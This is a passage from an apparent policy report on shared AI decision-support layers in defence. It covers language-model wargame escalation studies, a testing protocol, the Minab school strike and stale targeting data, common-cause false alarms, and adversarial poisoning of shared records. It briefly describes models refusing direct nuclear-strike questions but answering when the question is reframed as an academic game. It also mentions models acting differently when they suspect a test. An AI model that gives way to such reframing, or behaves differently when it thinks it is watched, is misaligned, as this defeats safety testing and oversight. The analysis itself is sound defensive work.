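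If everyone in a chain of command uses the same AI system, inconsistent advice could lead them to disagree about what to do. Suppose the frigate's captain asks about the patrol boats and gets "warn them by radio", while headquarters asks the same question and gets "fire warning shots". Each may believe that it has the answer the system reliably gives. An officer who already wants to shoot could also keep asking until the model recommends it, and the log would then show that the officer had acted on the model's advice.

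A consistent model can still be unsafe. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on Jensen's escalation prompts, and it chose nuclear use more often than any other model. A model that gives the same bad advice every time is easier to catch in testing, but if testers miss it, every headquarters on the layer will get that advice.

### Whether simple measures reduce escalation

Elbaum and Panter think much of the alarm is premature, because the early studies used models with their default settings and no instructions about escalation. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, to repeat the wargame by Rivera's team with changes that any user could make. They ran each version ten times. The escalation scale starts at −2 points, for steps such as opening peace talks.

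| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38 percent |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48 percent |
| Ask the model to weigh its aims against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28 percent |
| Ask the model to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57 percent |

The temperature setting controls how random a model's output is. Elbaum and Panter also added a 50-word summary of research on escalation, which lowered the score by only about 8 percent. With the de-escalation instruction, the model took no nuclear actions.

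These are large effects for so little effort, and Elbaum and Panter are right that a ministry should judge a system as its staff will use it. But their evidence doesn't support their conclusion that calls for restrictions are premature. They tested one small model in one scenario, which began with no invasion or cyberattack, so the study doesn't show whether the instructions would still work once a war had started. Ten runs without a nuclear action are also compatible with a true rate of up to 26 percent, by the same calculation as for the vessel labels. And they didn't measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so an instruction that made the model recommend restraint while boats were attacking would lower the escalation score even if it got sailors killed.

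Other studies give reason to doubt that asking a model to reflect reliably reduces escalation. Payne's models had to assess the risk of miscalculation on every turn, and nearly every game still reached the nuclear level. The step may have helped somewhat, since Payne had no comparison group without it. Touchent's experiment did have a comparison, and telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write out all its analysis in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 percent. But the instruction did not mention de-escalation, and the extra reasoning may have just made the model better at finding the winning move.

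Lowering the temperature makes a model give its most likely answer more often, which helps if dangerous answers are rare. But if the most likely answer is dangerous, a low temperature makes the model give it nearly every time.

Japanese prompts aren't a reliable fix either, despite what Touchent's title suggests. They made little difference to five of the nine models, or to Claude Sonnet when it was losing.

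### Objections to the simulations

Models may behave differently when they recognise a game. Touchent found that several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine played when the prompt presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. A refusal in testing is therefore weak evidence of safety, since an officer could get an answer by rewording the question as an exercise. A model might also be bolder in a game because nothing is at stake, or more careful because it suspects a test, so a launch in a board game is weak evidence of what the model would advise about real boats.

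Models may also repeat what the script tells them. Payne's briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures, and models playing that leader then wrote about using their reputation for unpredictability. Payne replies that every model played both sides and that the differences between models persisted whichever side they played. That is a good argument against the script explaining everything, but the script could still have made all the models more aggressive.

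Scoring scales contain judgements that a reader may not share. On the scale used by Rivera's team and by Elbaum and Panter, thirty offers of peace talks cancel out one nuclear attack. Payne counts any action scored at 450 or more as at least tactical nuclear use. A threat of a strategic strike scores 850, so a model that only made the threat would apparently count as having used nuclear weapons. Fixed lists of actions can also leave out useful options. Jensen's list had no option to ask for more information, consult an ally or send a private message, though a good adviser would often suggest one of these first. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation prompts, models chose it 19 percent of the time, often to combine listed options or attach conditions to them.

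The referee can also change the outcome, because in many simulations a language model decides what each action achieves. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) kept the players' moves and dice rolls fixed in nine games of a non-military exercise, and varied only how AI referees ruled on 378 actions. Running the same referee again changed 3 to 6 percent of the outcomes when it adjusted odds from a rulebook, and 14 to 16 percent when it set the odds freely. A panel of four AI referees reversed 40 of the rulebook's results, but the total number of successes changed by only 8, so most of the disagreement did not show in the overall success rate.

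In several of these studies the model acts alone, whereas in a decision-support system it advises an officer. The simulations could overstate the danger, because the officer may reject a reckless plan. But they could also understate it, because the model can do harm by leaving out an option that an officer with little time may never think of. Only tests with real officers can measure how far they follow such advice.

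It is also unclear what to compare the models with. *Human vs. Machine* had experts play the same game, but Jensen's team collected no human answers, partly because experts disagree so starkly that a fair sample would have to be large and varied. A game's design can also affect how people play. Drinkall cites a hypothesis that abstract, computer-assisted wargames lead to more escalation because they hide the human cost. If so, officers who see only Touchent's bare numbers might launch quite often too. *WGSR-Bench* (2025) compared people and models on skill rather than aggression. In its test of strategic reasoning in wargames, three groups of people beat three language models, and even the weakest group scored nearly 29 points higher than the best model. The models were from early 2025 or before, so the gap may well have closed.

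All of these results are limited by their age. The newest Claude model in the escalation studies is Opus 4.6, and Epstein was already using Opus 5 as a referee in October 2026. If the Pentagon meets its target of adopting new models within 30 days of release, its staff will usually use models that no published study covers. A ministry therefore has to run its own tests.

### A test protocol for a defence ministry

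Arden's ministry could use the following protocol before it lets a language model suggest responses to a crisis, and again after each change of model, instructions or settings.

1. Test the system as staff will use it, with the same instructions, documents, tools and temperature. A bare model may behave differently.
2. Write about 20 scenarios from the hazard analysis. Include the rescue boats, the failed software update and a real attack, so that a model can't pass by always advising restraint. Let the model wait, ask for information, contact the other side, make a concession or answer in its own words.
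3. Set the limits in advance. For example, the model might fail if it recommends force beyond the government's orders in more than 1 in 100 runs, or if it fails to recommend defensive fire in more than 1 in 20 real attacks.
4. Change one thing at a time: the deadline, the names of the countries, the working language, the order of the options, and whether the prompt describes a game or a real event.
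5. Run each version of the most serious scenarios at least 300 times, the minimum for checking a limit of 1 in 100. Twenty scenarios in six versions each would need 36,000 runs, about a tenth of the number of answers that Jensen's team collected. Long games cost more, so the ministry could run fewer of those and use them to look for advice that worsens over time.
6. Report the average, the worst run and the disagreement between repeated runs separately. Officers should read every run that broke a limit, since the cause may be a misleading scenario rather than the model.
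7. Use fixed rules to decide what each action achieves wherever possible. If an AI referee is necessary, run it twice on the same moves and publish how many results changed.
8. Give the same scenarios to at least 30 officers working alone, and record the whole spread of their answers. Then give a similar group the model's advice and compare their decisions. Include some advice that the testers know to be bad.
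9. Test every safeguard in every scenario, including those where war has already begun. Reject an instruction that reduces escalation only by making the model miss real attacks.
10. Limit the model's job according to the results. If it summarises reports well but breaks the limits on force, the ministry can keep the summaries and block requests for military options, then check the logs to see whether staff have found a way around the block.

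## Choosing which data to share and which sources to keep independent

A language model can pass every crisis test and still recommend firing on rescue boats if the record it reads lists them as attackers. Arden's engineers therefore have to decide which records all applications should share and which sources should stay separate so that comparing them can reveal errors.

Sharing data could let the captain see the coastguard's distress call. A supply officer who knows that the supply ship broke down last night could notice that the map still shows it moving and correct the entry for everyone. An ally could spot the sinking fishing boat by satellite and tell Arden.

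But mistakes spread as easily as corrections. In the best-documented case from a real war, a correct observation was never shared, and many people trusted a wrong record.

### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Officers at US Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated data that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) supplied.

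The school building had once been part of the base, but the newspaper's analysis of satellite images showed that a fence went up between them years earlier, at some point from 2013 to 2016. The watchtowers were removed, three public entrances were opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) dates the wall to 2015 and notes that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

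The official record still described a military site. DIA maintains a database of thousands of possible targets, and each entry has an agency responsible for keeping it current. A person familiar with the process told the Post that responsibility for this site probably lay with either DIA or Central Command's own intelligence staff. According to The New York Times, Iran's navy had not been a priority for DIA, which concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea.

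One analyst did notice the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a digital tool not linked to the official target database, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Обо всем знали* (2026), a Russian translation of a report by Katrina Manson. The note never reached commanders. Other staff reviewed the site several times in later years without correcting the database. A US official gave AP a similar account and added that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school.

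Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* (2026). Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed these alerts and approved the strikes. Two of his sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

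Other checks could have caught the mistake. Intelligence officers are expected to update old DIA data with newer satellite images. An optional process called target vetting tests the intelligence behind a target, and a former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip this on the first day of a campaign. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting for Minab. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) points out that the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target. It also says that US forces had improved their procedures in recent years by using several intelligence sources and teams that advised on civilians nearby.

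The number of deaths is uncertain. Iranian officials reported at least 175, while Iranian state media reported 168. AP gives 168 as the total, but Cohen gives it as the number of children and adds 14 adults. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, identified 157 dead by name, including 123 children, and told AP that the toll was between 157 and 168. A UN fact-finding mission also counted 157 dead, including 123 children. It found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

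### Human error or too much trust in AI

Early reports mostly blamed people. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, drew on former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. In his account, the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets, while the Minab compound probably came from a list of fixed sites the United States had built up over decades. He thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a simple internet search could have turned up the school. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, groups the strike with two earlier ones in Afghanistan, one that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and another that killed 10 civilians in 2021.

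In September, Bloomberg reported a larger role for AI, citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes's summary of the investigation, the Maven Smart System (MSS) included the school site among its recommended targets for the first day, and some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, adds that some staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, which it did not do. Erfan writes an openly partisan newsletter, and the headline overstates AI's role. The article also lists outdated intelligence and deep staff cuts, which had reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no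 evidence its software was to blame.

These accounts are compatible because they explain different parts of the failure. People created the old label and failed to correct it. Too much trust in Maven may help explain why nobody caught the error in the final days. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and software had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. If staff assumed that the software was checking the age of the intelligence, they showed the less familiar form of automation bias, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

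Albergotti is probably right that AI could have found the school, but that counts against the way the military used it. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that such platforms can flag the age of data and prompt users to get newer images. If old data did enter the system, the paper considers this a preventable failure to configure it properly.

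CNN's sources say commanders bypassed warnings, whereas Bloomberg's say the platform gave no warning. Both could be right if the warnings stayed in the target-development platform when the record moved into Maven, or if commanders dismissed a general warning that the officers preparing the lists never saw. The first problem calls for engineers to transfer warnings along with the data, and the second for a rule on who may dismiss a warning and on what grounds.

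The evidence for the stale record is strong, since satellite images support it and several news organisations found their own sources. Maven's role is less certain. EconoTimes, Erfan and two other outlets describe it, but they all rely on Bloomberg, so they should count as one source. People involved in an inquiry may also have reasons to shift blame to another agency or to the software.

Minab was a targeting error inside a war the United States had already chosen to fight. Nothing made public so far suggests the record led either government to misjudge the other's strength or intentions, so the strike is not a case of miscalculation between states. It does show how false information can lead to a lawfully authorised order with terrible results. A 1999 incident described in The New York Times came closer to a crisis between major powers. The CIA gave the military wrong targeting data based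 partly on outdated maps, and an American airstrike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese citizens. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

### What has changed and what remains unreleased

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to MSS, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which also draws on Bloomberg. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military uses more open-source information and has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. But Maven still cannot correct the authoritative intelligence databases. The reports include no error rates, so readers cannot tell how many stale records the new checks would catch.

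The officer who led the Pentagon's inquiry submitted a report to Central Command in April. It was still unreleased on 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). President Trump has said he doesn't think the United States carried out the strike. The military has not formally accepted responsibility, but Central Command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

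The public therefore doesn't know who approved the target, who saw the warnings, or whether a language model helped choose it. The New York Times reported that Claude, the Anthropic model in Maven, does not directly create targets, but The Decoder reported that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

As of early July, the Pentagon had also not ordered the third stage of its usual damage assessment, in which DIA analysts review all the relevant intelligence. An official told CNN the independent inquiry replaced this stage. Cohen's sources said both could have gone ahead together. They also said Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the inquiry's interviews had revealed, although commanders still launching strikes could have used it. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer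 afterwards, because without such checks a military can't know whether its tools make things better or worse.

### The trouble with a "single source of truth"

Stanley used the phrase "single source of truth" for the War Data Platform. To software engineers, it means only that every application reads each fact from one authoritative place, so that copies cannot diverge. If Arden's depot has 400 tonnes of fuel, the planner and the supply officer should both see 400.

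Under this arrangement, everyone sees the same value even if it is wrong. The official target database was already meant to be the authoritative record at Minab, decades before anyone connected a language model to it. Built in the 1980s, it still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, according to The Decoder.

The same problem has come up elsewhere. A former senior intelligence official told Manson that some target data on Syria was 10 to 20 years out of date in the mid-2010s. At least two databases that analysts use for notes on images have never been connected to the official one.

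Manson also describes an unpublished Pentagon document on targeting, revised in April 2026, that calls for standardised intelligence across the whole targeting system and warns against relying on local databases. That is good advice if the local databases are old copies of the official one. But the 2019 note was outside the official database, so an officer who followed the advice strictly would have had a reason to ignore the note.

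Arden can keep one authoritative record for its forces to act on while letting other tools show information that contradicts it. The analyst's note would then appear beside the official label as soon as the analyst wrote it. Officers could look up facts in one place, but those facts would still come from several sources that can conflict.

### When two alarms share one cause

Agreement between two sources is convincing only to the extent that they could have disagreed. A calculation shows how quickly a shared fault makes their agreement less convincing.

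Suppose Arden has two warning channels for an attack on the island, one based on coastal radar and the other on intercepted radio messages. In any given hour, each has a probability of 0.01 of raising a false alarm. If the channels are independent, the probability that both do so in the same hour is:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

That is one hour in 10,000. Now suppose both channels run on the same server, and 10 percent of each channel's false alarms come from a fault in the server that sets off both at once. The calculation has three steps:

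1. The shared fault occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.
2. Each channel's other false alarms have probability 0.01 − 0.001 = 0.009. They coincide by chance with probability 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081.
3. The total probability of a double false alarm is 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081, or about 0.00108.

(Step 3 ignores tiny overlaps that do not affect the result at this precision.) Double false alarms are now about eleven times as common, and more than nine in ten of them come from the server. Each channel still has a 1 percent false alarm rate, so testers who examined the channels separately would find nothing wrong.

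The shared fault makes a double alarm less likely to be real. Suppose the probability of an attack in any peacetime hour is 0.00001, and the probability that both channels detect a real attack is 0.9. In 10 million hours there would be about 100 attacks, which would cause about 90 double alarms. Independent channels would also produce about 1,000 double false alarms, so the chance that a double alarm is real would be 90 out of 1,090, or about 8 percent. With the shared fault there would be about 10,810 double false alarms, and the chance would fall to 90 out of 10,900, or about 0.8 percent.

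The table repeats the calculation for other shares of common false alarms.

| Share of each channel's false alarms with a common cause | Probability of a double false alarm | Chance that a double alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | 8.3 percent |
| 1 percent | 0.0002 | 4.3 percent |
| 10 percent | 0.0011 | 0.8 percent |
| 50 percent | 0.0050 | 0.2 percent |
| All | 0.0100 | 0.09 percent |

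Even a 1 percent share nearly halves the value of the second channel's agreement. In the bottom row, the second channel adds nothing because it raises a false alarm whenever the first one does.

In peacetime, an officer should doubt a double alarm in every row. The shared fault may do more harm in a crisis, when people are more willing to believe what they see. If the chance of an attack is 1 percent in any hour, a double alarm is false about 1 time in 90 when the channels are independent, and about 1 time in 9 with the 10 percent common cause. An officer who wrongly assumes that the channels are independent might fire without another check.

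A third channel helps only if it is separate. Suppose it also has a false alarm rate of 1 percent and would confirm 90 percent of the real attacks that the first two detect. If it runs on the same server and fails when that server does, the chance that a triple alarm in peacetime is real stays at about 0.8 percent. If it shares nothing with the other two, the chance rises to about 43 percent. Nuclear warning systems combine different kinds of sensors for a similar reason.

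Shared faults also make it more likely that both channels will miss a real attack. If each channel independently misses 5 percent of attacks, both will miss the same attack 1 time in 400. If a tenth of each channel's misses come from a shared fault, this rises to about 1 in 140.

Arden won't know the true share in advance, but can estimate it by counting how often both channels raise false alarms together. In 10,000 hours, a little over a year, this would happen about once if the channels were independent and about eleven times if they had a 10 percent common cause. Engineers can get a quicker answer by deliberately breaking each component that the dependency map shows is shared and checking whether both channels raise an alarm.

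### Recording where data came from and when it expires

A label such as "military facility" should carry its provenance, including the evidence for it and the person or model that assigned it. Applications must keep these details when they summarise or copy the label. Otherwise a language model could present a ten-year-old guess as a current fact.

Records need separate fields for the date of the evidence and the date of the last review. Staff reportedly reviewed the Minab site several times, and each review could have made the record look current even if nobody had compared it with a new image. A useful record would show "last reviewed 2024, newest image examined 2015" (invented dates), so that readers could see that the evidence might be out of date.

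Old images only partly explain Minab, however. Staff reportedly used pictures that were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. But Erfan, citing Bloomberg, describes a 2018 satellite image that already showed painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. If both reports are accurate, someone looking with an open mind could have recognized the school even in the outdated pictures. The label was probably older than the pictures and may have shaped how people interpreted them. The label therefore needs an expiry date too, because one on the images alone would have missed this problem.

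Facts go out of date at different rates. A patrol boat's recorded position is wrong within minutes, while the use of a building may stay the same for years and the depth of a harbour for decades. Arden's engineers should set a time limit for each kind of record, with a shorter one for buildings near homes or schools.

They also have to decide what happens when a record expires. Deleting the record would be dangerous, because a hostile boat would vanish from the map when the radar lost it. The map could instead show the boat's last known position and how old that position is. For a planned target, the software could block approval until somebody has examined new evidence, which is a stronger safeguard than a warning alone, as the reports about bypassed alerts suggest.

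A strict block might leave Arden unable to defend itself if its records all expired just before an attack. Updating them could be slow. After relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, American intelligence staff needed more than a year to update the critical information on several thousand old targets, according to Manson. Analysts can avoid most of this problem by rechecking records steadily. With 6,000 records and a limit of one year, they would have to recheck about 16 a day.

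In an emergency, a named officer could override the block for one target at a time and write down the reason. Arden should forbid overriding it for a whole list at once, because that makes it too easy to skip a record that needs attention.

Lists of protected sites also go out of date. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told AP that people there knew the lists were outdated, and that staff cuts stopped the office's work on updating them. Software that treats a building's absence from such a list as proof that it is not a school would carry the list's error into a second record.

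### Keeping disagreement visible

When two sources conflict, a shared layer usually has to display just one value. It might be the newest, the one from the most senior agency or the one to which a model assigns the highest confidence score. Any of these rules can hide the conflict from the officer who needs to know about it. Linking the official database to the system that held the analyst's note would have made no difference at Minab if the database always took precedence.

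The layer should show both claims when the difference between them could change a decision about using force. The school's entry might have read "IRGC facility (official database)" and "school (analyst's note, 2019)", marked as unresolved. The layer need not display a disagreement about the spelling of the town's name, because officers who see hundreds of trivial conflicts will soon ignore the important ones too.

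Every unresolved conflict in the data also needs an owner and a deadline. The Post's source could name only two probable owners for the Minab record, which suggests that responsibility may not have been obvious even to insiders. If the owner misses the deadline, the target should become unavailable until they answer.

If Maven could correct the official database itself, a model's mistake would become the official record and spread to every other application that uses the database. It would be safer to let the model attach a challenge to an entry, which it could not then remove, and leave the correction to a person who has looked at the evidence. The Decoder describes a similar proposal, in which software compares targets with public services such as Google Maps and flags anomalies for human review.

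### Deciding what to process separately

Two screens can show different data and still share a weakness. The radar and radio channels have different sensors, but they could depend on the same clock, translation model or list of known ships. For each pair of sources that officers treat as confirming each other, reviewers should use the dependency map to list every component the two sources share.

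Complete separation is expensive, so Arden should reserve it for decisions it could not undo. One model and one database are probably enough for a fuel forecast. But before the frigate fires first, at least one piece of confirming evidence should come from a sensor, model and record that had no part in the original warning. A lookout with binoculars could provide that evidence if nobody has told them what to expect.

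The order in which people share information matters as well. Suppose two analysts examine the same satellite image. If the first writes "barracks" in the shared record, the second is likely to see a barracks. Arden could have the second analyst record a judgement before seeing the first one's label, then combine the two. This would take a few more minutes, but it would prevent the second analyst from copying the first. Their judgements would still not be fully independent, since a blurred image could mislead both of them.

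A second AI model can help in the same way if engineers keep the first model's conclusion out of its input. But models from different companies may have been trained on much of the same public data and make the same mistakes. Testers should measure how often both models are wrong on the same cases instead of assuming that models from different suppliers make independent errors.

### Data that an adversary has planted

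So far the shared faults have been accidents, but an adversary can also cause them by poisoning a model's training data. Planting false material in the live records that the model reads may be easier, because it needs no access to the model's training.

Sharing data makes both attacks more rewarding. If Arden's intelligence, planning and supply staff had separate databases, Belmar would have to deceive all three. With a common record, one false entry may be enough, and the three departments will then appear to confirm it. The 10 percent in the calculation above is not reassuring here, because an intelligent adversary would look for the component that all the channels share.

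Provenance helps staff trace a planted entry and withdraw everything that depends on it. Arden should also limit who can change important records, keep earlier versions, and hold a separate copy that ordinary users cannot edit. Staff could then investigate any sudden difference between the live record and the protected copy.

The greater use of open sources since Minab brings this problem. A public map may correctly show a school that the military database has missed. But Belmar's intelligence service could mark a missile depot as a school, or delete a real school from the map in the hope that Arden will bomb it and lose its allies' support. A public listing should therefore prompt another look at the site with a source that the adversary cannot edit, but should not be enough on its own to add or remove a target.

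### What to share with allies

Allies can fill gaps that internal sharing cannot. Many of the targets on the American and Israeli lists came from Israeli intelligence, two people familiar with the planning told the Post. It is not known whether any of it concerned the school, and Israel has said it had no connection to the strike. Two Israeli officials said nobody had cross-checked this target with the Israeli military beforehand. Such a check might have exposed the error if Israel had its own recent information, but if Israel's record came from the American database, its agreement would have been no evidence that the target was valid.

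The same thing could happen to Arden by accident. Suppose Arden's vision model labels a vessel "missile boat" and headquarters passes the label to an ally, Corran. Corran's analysts include it in their morning summary. Arden's language model reads the summary and reports that an allied service has confirmed the sighting, although the only evidence is still Arden's own label.

A tag that stays with the label would let Arden's software recognise the label and avoid counting it twice. But intelligence services often conceal a report's source to protect an agent or a secret sensor. Corran could give each hidden source a random code, so that Arden could see that two reports had the same source without learning what the source was.

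Limits on access should distinguish between reading and writing. Corran may need to read Arden's map of the strait, but it rarely needs to change Arden's official records. If Corran's analysts think a label is wrong, they can attach a challenge to it, as Arden's own staff would. A spy or a faulty model in Corran's headquarters could then add false challenges but could not rewrite the map for both countries.

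The two allies should exchange observations, such as images and radar tracks, as well as conclusions. Arden's analysts can check an image for themselves, but they can do little to check the label "hostile" without the evidence behind it. For the most serious warnings, each country could reach its own assessment before it sees the other's. This would take a few extra minutes and require both to keep enough trained analysts, which a small ally may not be able to afford.

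Tighter limits on sharing can add risk, even within one country's forces. Cohen's sources complained that the Pentagon and Central Command were restricting basic planning details that the services had normally shared. One said that such siloing stops the services from covering "each other's weaknesses". Arden should therefore check what each restriction protects. Hiding an agent's name or stopping Corran from overwriting a record has a clear purpose, but keeping Corran from learning about a distress call could lead to deaths.

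## Choosing how tightly to link warning, decision and action

Better records will prevent some errors, but others will still reach the captain's screen. The harm those errors do depends partly on how long people have to find them before somebody acts. Arden's engineers control much of that time, because they decide how quickly a warning turns into a list of options, an order and a launch.

### Why tightly coupled systems surprise their operators

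The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of such failures after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) explains the theory's two conditions, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators can't immediately understand. Perrow argued that if the system is also tightly coupled, small faults will sometimes combine and spread before anyone can work out what is happening. He called these accidents "normal" because he thought they were inevitable, and he concluded that nobody should build such a system if its accidents would be catastrophic.

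Perrow doubted that extra safety devices would help, because each one adds complexity. Engineers had installed a piece of zirconium in the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature. In 1966 it broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this theory to the military and found a hidden history of close calls in formerly classified archives on American nuclear weapons. In *Limits of safety*, a conference abstract, he gives three reasons why organisations that manage nuclear weapons can't be fully safe. Their backup devices often share hidden faults, tight coupling makes one failure lead quickly to others, and their members' parochial interests get in the way of learning from accidents.

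Other researchers replied that some organisations they studied, including aircraft carriers and American air traffic control, run dangerous operations for years with very few accidents. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists features that this research recommends, including independent channels that back each other up, authority for the people closest to a danger, constant training, and learning from near misses.

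Dulac and colleagues criticise both camps. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling. Controllers keep aircraft far apart, so they have time to correct a mistake before it causes a collision. The carriers also had slack when researchers observed them, because it was peacetime and crews could delay or divert flights. In combat, by contrast, the cruiser USS Vincennes mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner. Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow was too pessimistic, since engineers can simplify a system, decouple its parts or add interlocks, which prevent a step until some condition is met.

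Leveson promotes a rival approach to safety, so this verdict is not neutral. The paper also found no statistics comparing carrier accidents in peace and war. Its point about slack is still persuasive. A shared AI layer will almost certainly be interactively complex, because its users keep connecting things in new ways, but how tightly it is coupled is largely a choice.

### How a shared layer changes the time available

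The AI layer links warning, decision and action more tightly when its output goes straight into the next step. Suppose the label "attack formation" makes the planning software draft a strike, reserve a missile and alert the weapons crew, all within seconds. The captain still has to approve the strike, but by then the crew is already getting ready to fire.

*The Autonomous Conductor*, a spring 2026 essay from Project Ploughshares, warns that faster targeting and less time for verification can make inadvertent escalation more likely. It also describes action bias, the tendency to act even when doing nothing would be better. The essay doesn't measure either effect.

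The same software loosens coupling if it shortens preparation without moving the deadline for action. That is how the captain's 5 minutes to think about the patrol boats became 13. But headquarters could easily use up the extra 8 minutes by expecting an earlier decision or giving the captain more boats to deal with. Arden can protect those minutes with a rule that ties the decision to the danger instead of to when the software finishes. For example, the captain might wait to decide until the boats reach a set distance or open fire.

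### How many errors people find in time

A simple model shows how much the available time matters. Suppose people take 30 minutes on average to discover an error, and that an undiscovered error is equally likely to come to light in any minute, however long people have already been looking. Discovery times then follow what statisticians call an exponential distribution, and the share of errors found within T minutes is:

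1 − exp(−T/30)

The table compares this with a layer that helps people find errors in 10 minutes on average.

| Time before action | Found if the average is 30 minutes | Found if the average is 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3 percent | 10 percent |
| 5 minutes | 15 percent | 39 percent |
| 30 minutes | 63 percent | 95 percent |
| 2 hours | 98 percent | Over 99.9 percent |

Even at the slower rate of checking, people find about 98 percent of errors in two hours, but they find only about 15 percent in five minutes. Tripling the rate raises the five-minute figure only to 39 percent, so an armed force that adopts better checking tools and also cuts its decision time from two hours to five minutes will act on far more errors than before. To keep finding 98 percent in five minutes, it would have to find errors in 75 seconds on average. The share of errors found depends only on the ratio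 of the time available to the average time needed to find an error, so a faster layer catches as many errors as the old process only if it speeds up checking at least as much as it speeds up action.

The 30 minutes is an invented figure, and real discovery is less regular than the formula. Suppose half of all errors take 5 minutes on average to find and the other half take 55. The overall average is still 30 minutes, but people now find 36 percent of errors in the first 5 minutes and only 94 percent within two hours. People can't find some errors until a satellite passes over or a lookout sees the boats. Others may last for years, as the error in the record of the school at Minab did.

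The formula also assumes that somebody is looking for errors and that whoever finds one can still stop the action. It leaves out what could be lost by waiting. Arden should therefore plant errors during exercises, record how long each one takes to find, and use the full spread of times as well as the average.

### A missile in Pakistan and an airliner over Tehran

Two incidents from South Asia and the Middle East show why time matters. Neither is about AI, but in both an air defence crew saw an object on radar that could have been an attack and did not receive an explanation in time.

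On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. The government later dismissed three air force officers for departing from procedure, according to DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap*. The air force's inquiry found that nobody had made sure the missiles' combat connectors were disconnected before their launcher moved, Kazmi reports. One of the dismissed officers blamed colleagues for overriding on-screen warnings.

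The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) reconstructs the flight. Pakistan's radar picked up the missile at 18:43:43, and it crashed near the town of Mian Channu at 18:50:29, less than seven minutes later. In the timing model, that would be enough time to find about a fifth of errors. India apparently had no way to abort the flight. Pakistan didn't try to shoot the missile down, and its officials explained that wartime measures differ from peacetime ones.

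Pakistan prepared to retaliate with a similar missile but held off because an initial assessment indicated that something was wrong, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022). The missile had damaged some property but caused no casualties. A single unarmed missile in a calm period left Pakistan's forces intact, so its commanders lost little by waiting. The most useful time therefore probably came after the crash. India did little to help Pakistan use that time, as it did not use the military hotline and took two days to make a public statement.

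Waiting would have been harder in a crisis. According to USIP, an American peace institute, the same accident could have been catastrophic during the two countries' 2019 confrontation. The Indian government later told a court that the accident could have led to war, The Wire reported. India first deliberately used cruise missiles against Pakistan in May 2025, according to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May*. NDTV reported that an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether a BrahMos flying towards an air base might carry a nuclear warhead. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* treats that figure as an unverified perception.

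Iran's air defence crews were already expecting an attack on 8 January 2020. About four hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at two Iraqi bases that housed American troops. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) gives the sequence after the airliner took off from Tehran, based largely on Iran's own reports:

- 06:13:56: A missile operator classifies the aircraft as a threat, probably mistaking it for a cruise missile.
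- 06:14:19: The operator reports the target to a coordination centre, but the message never arrives.
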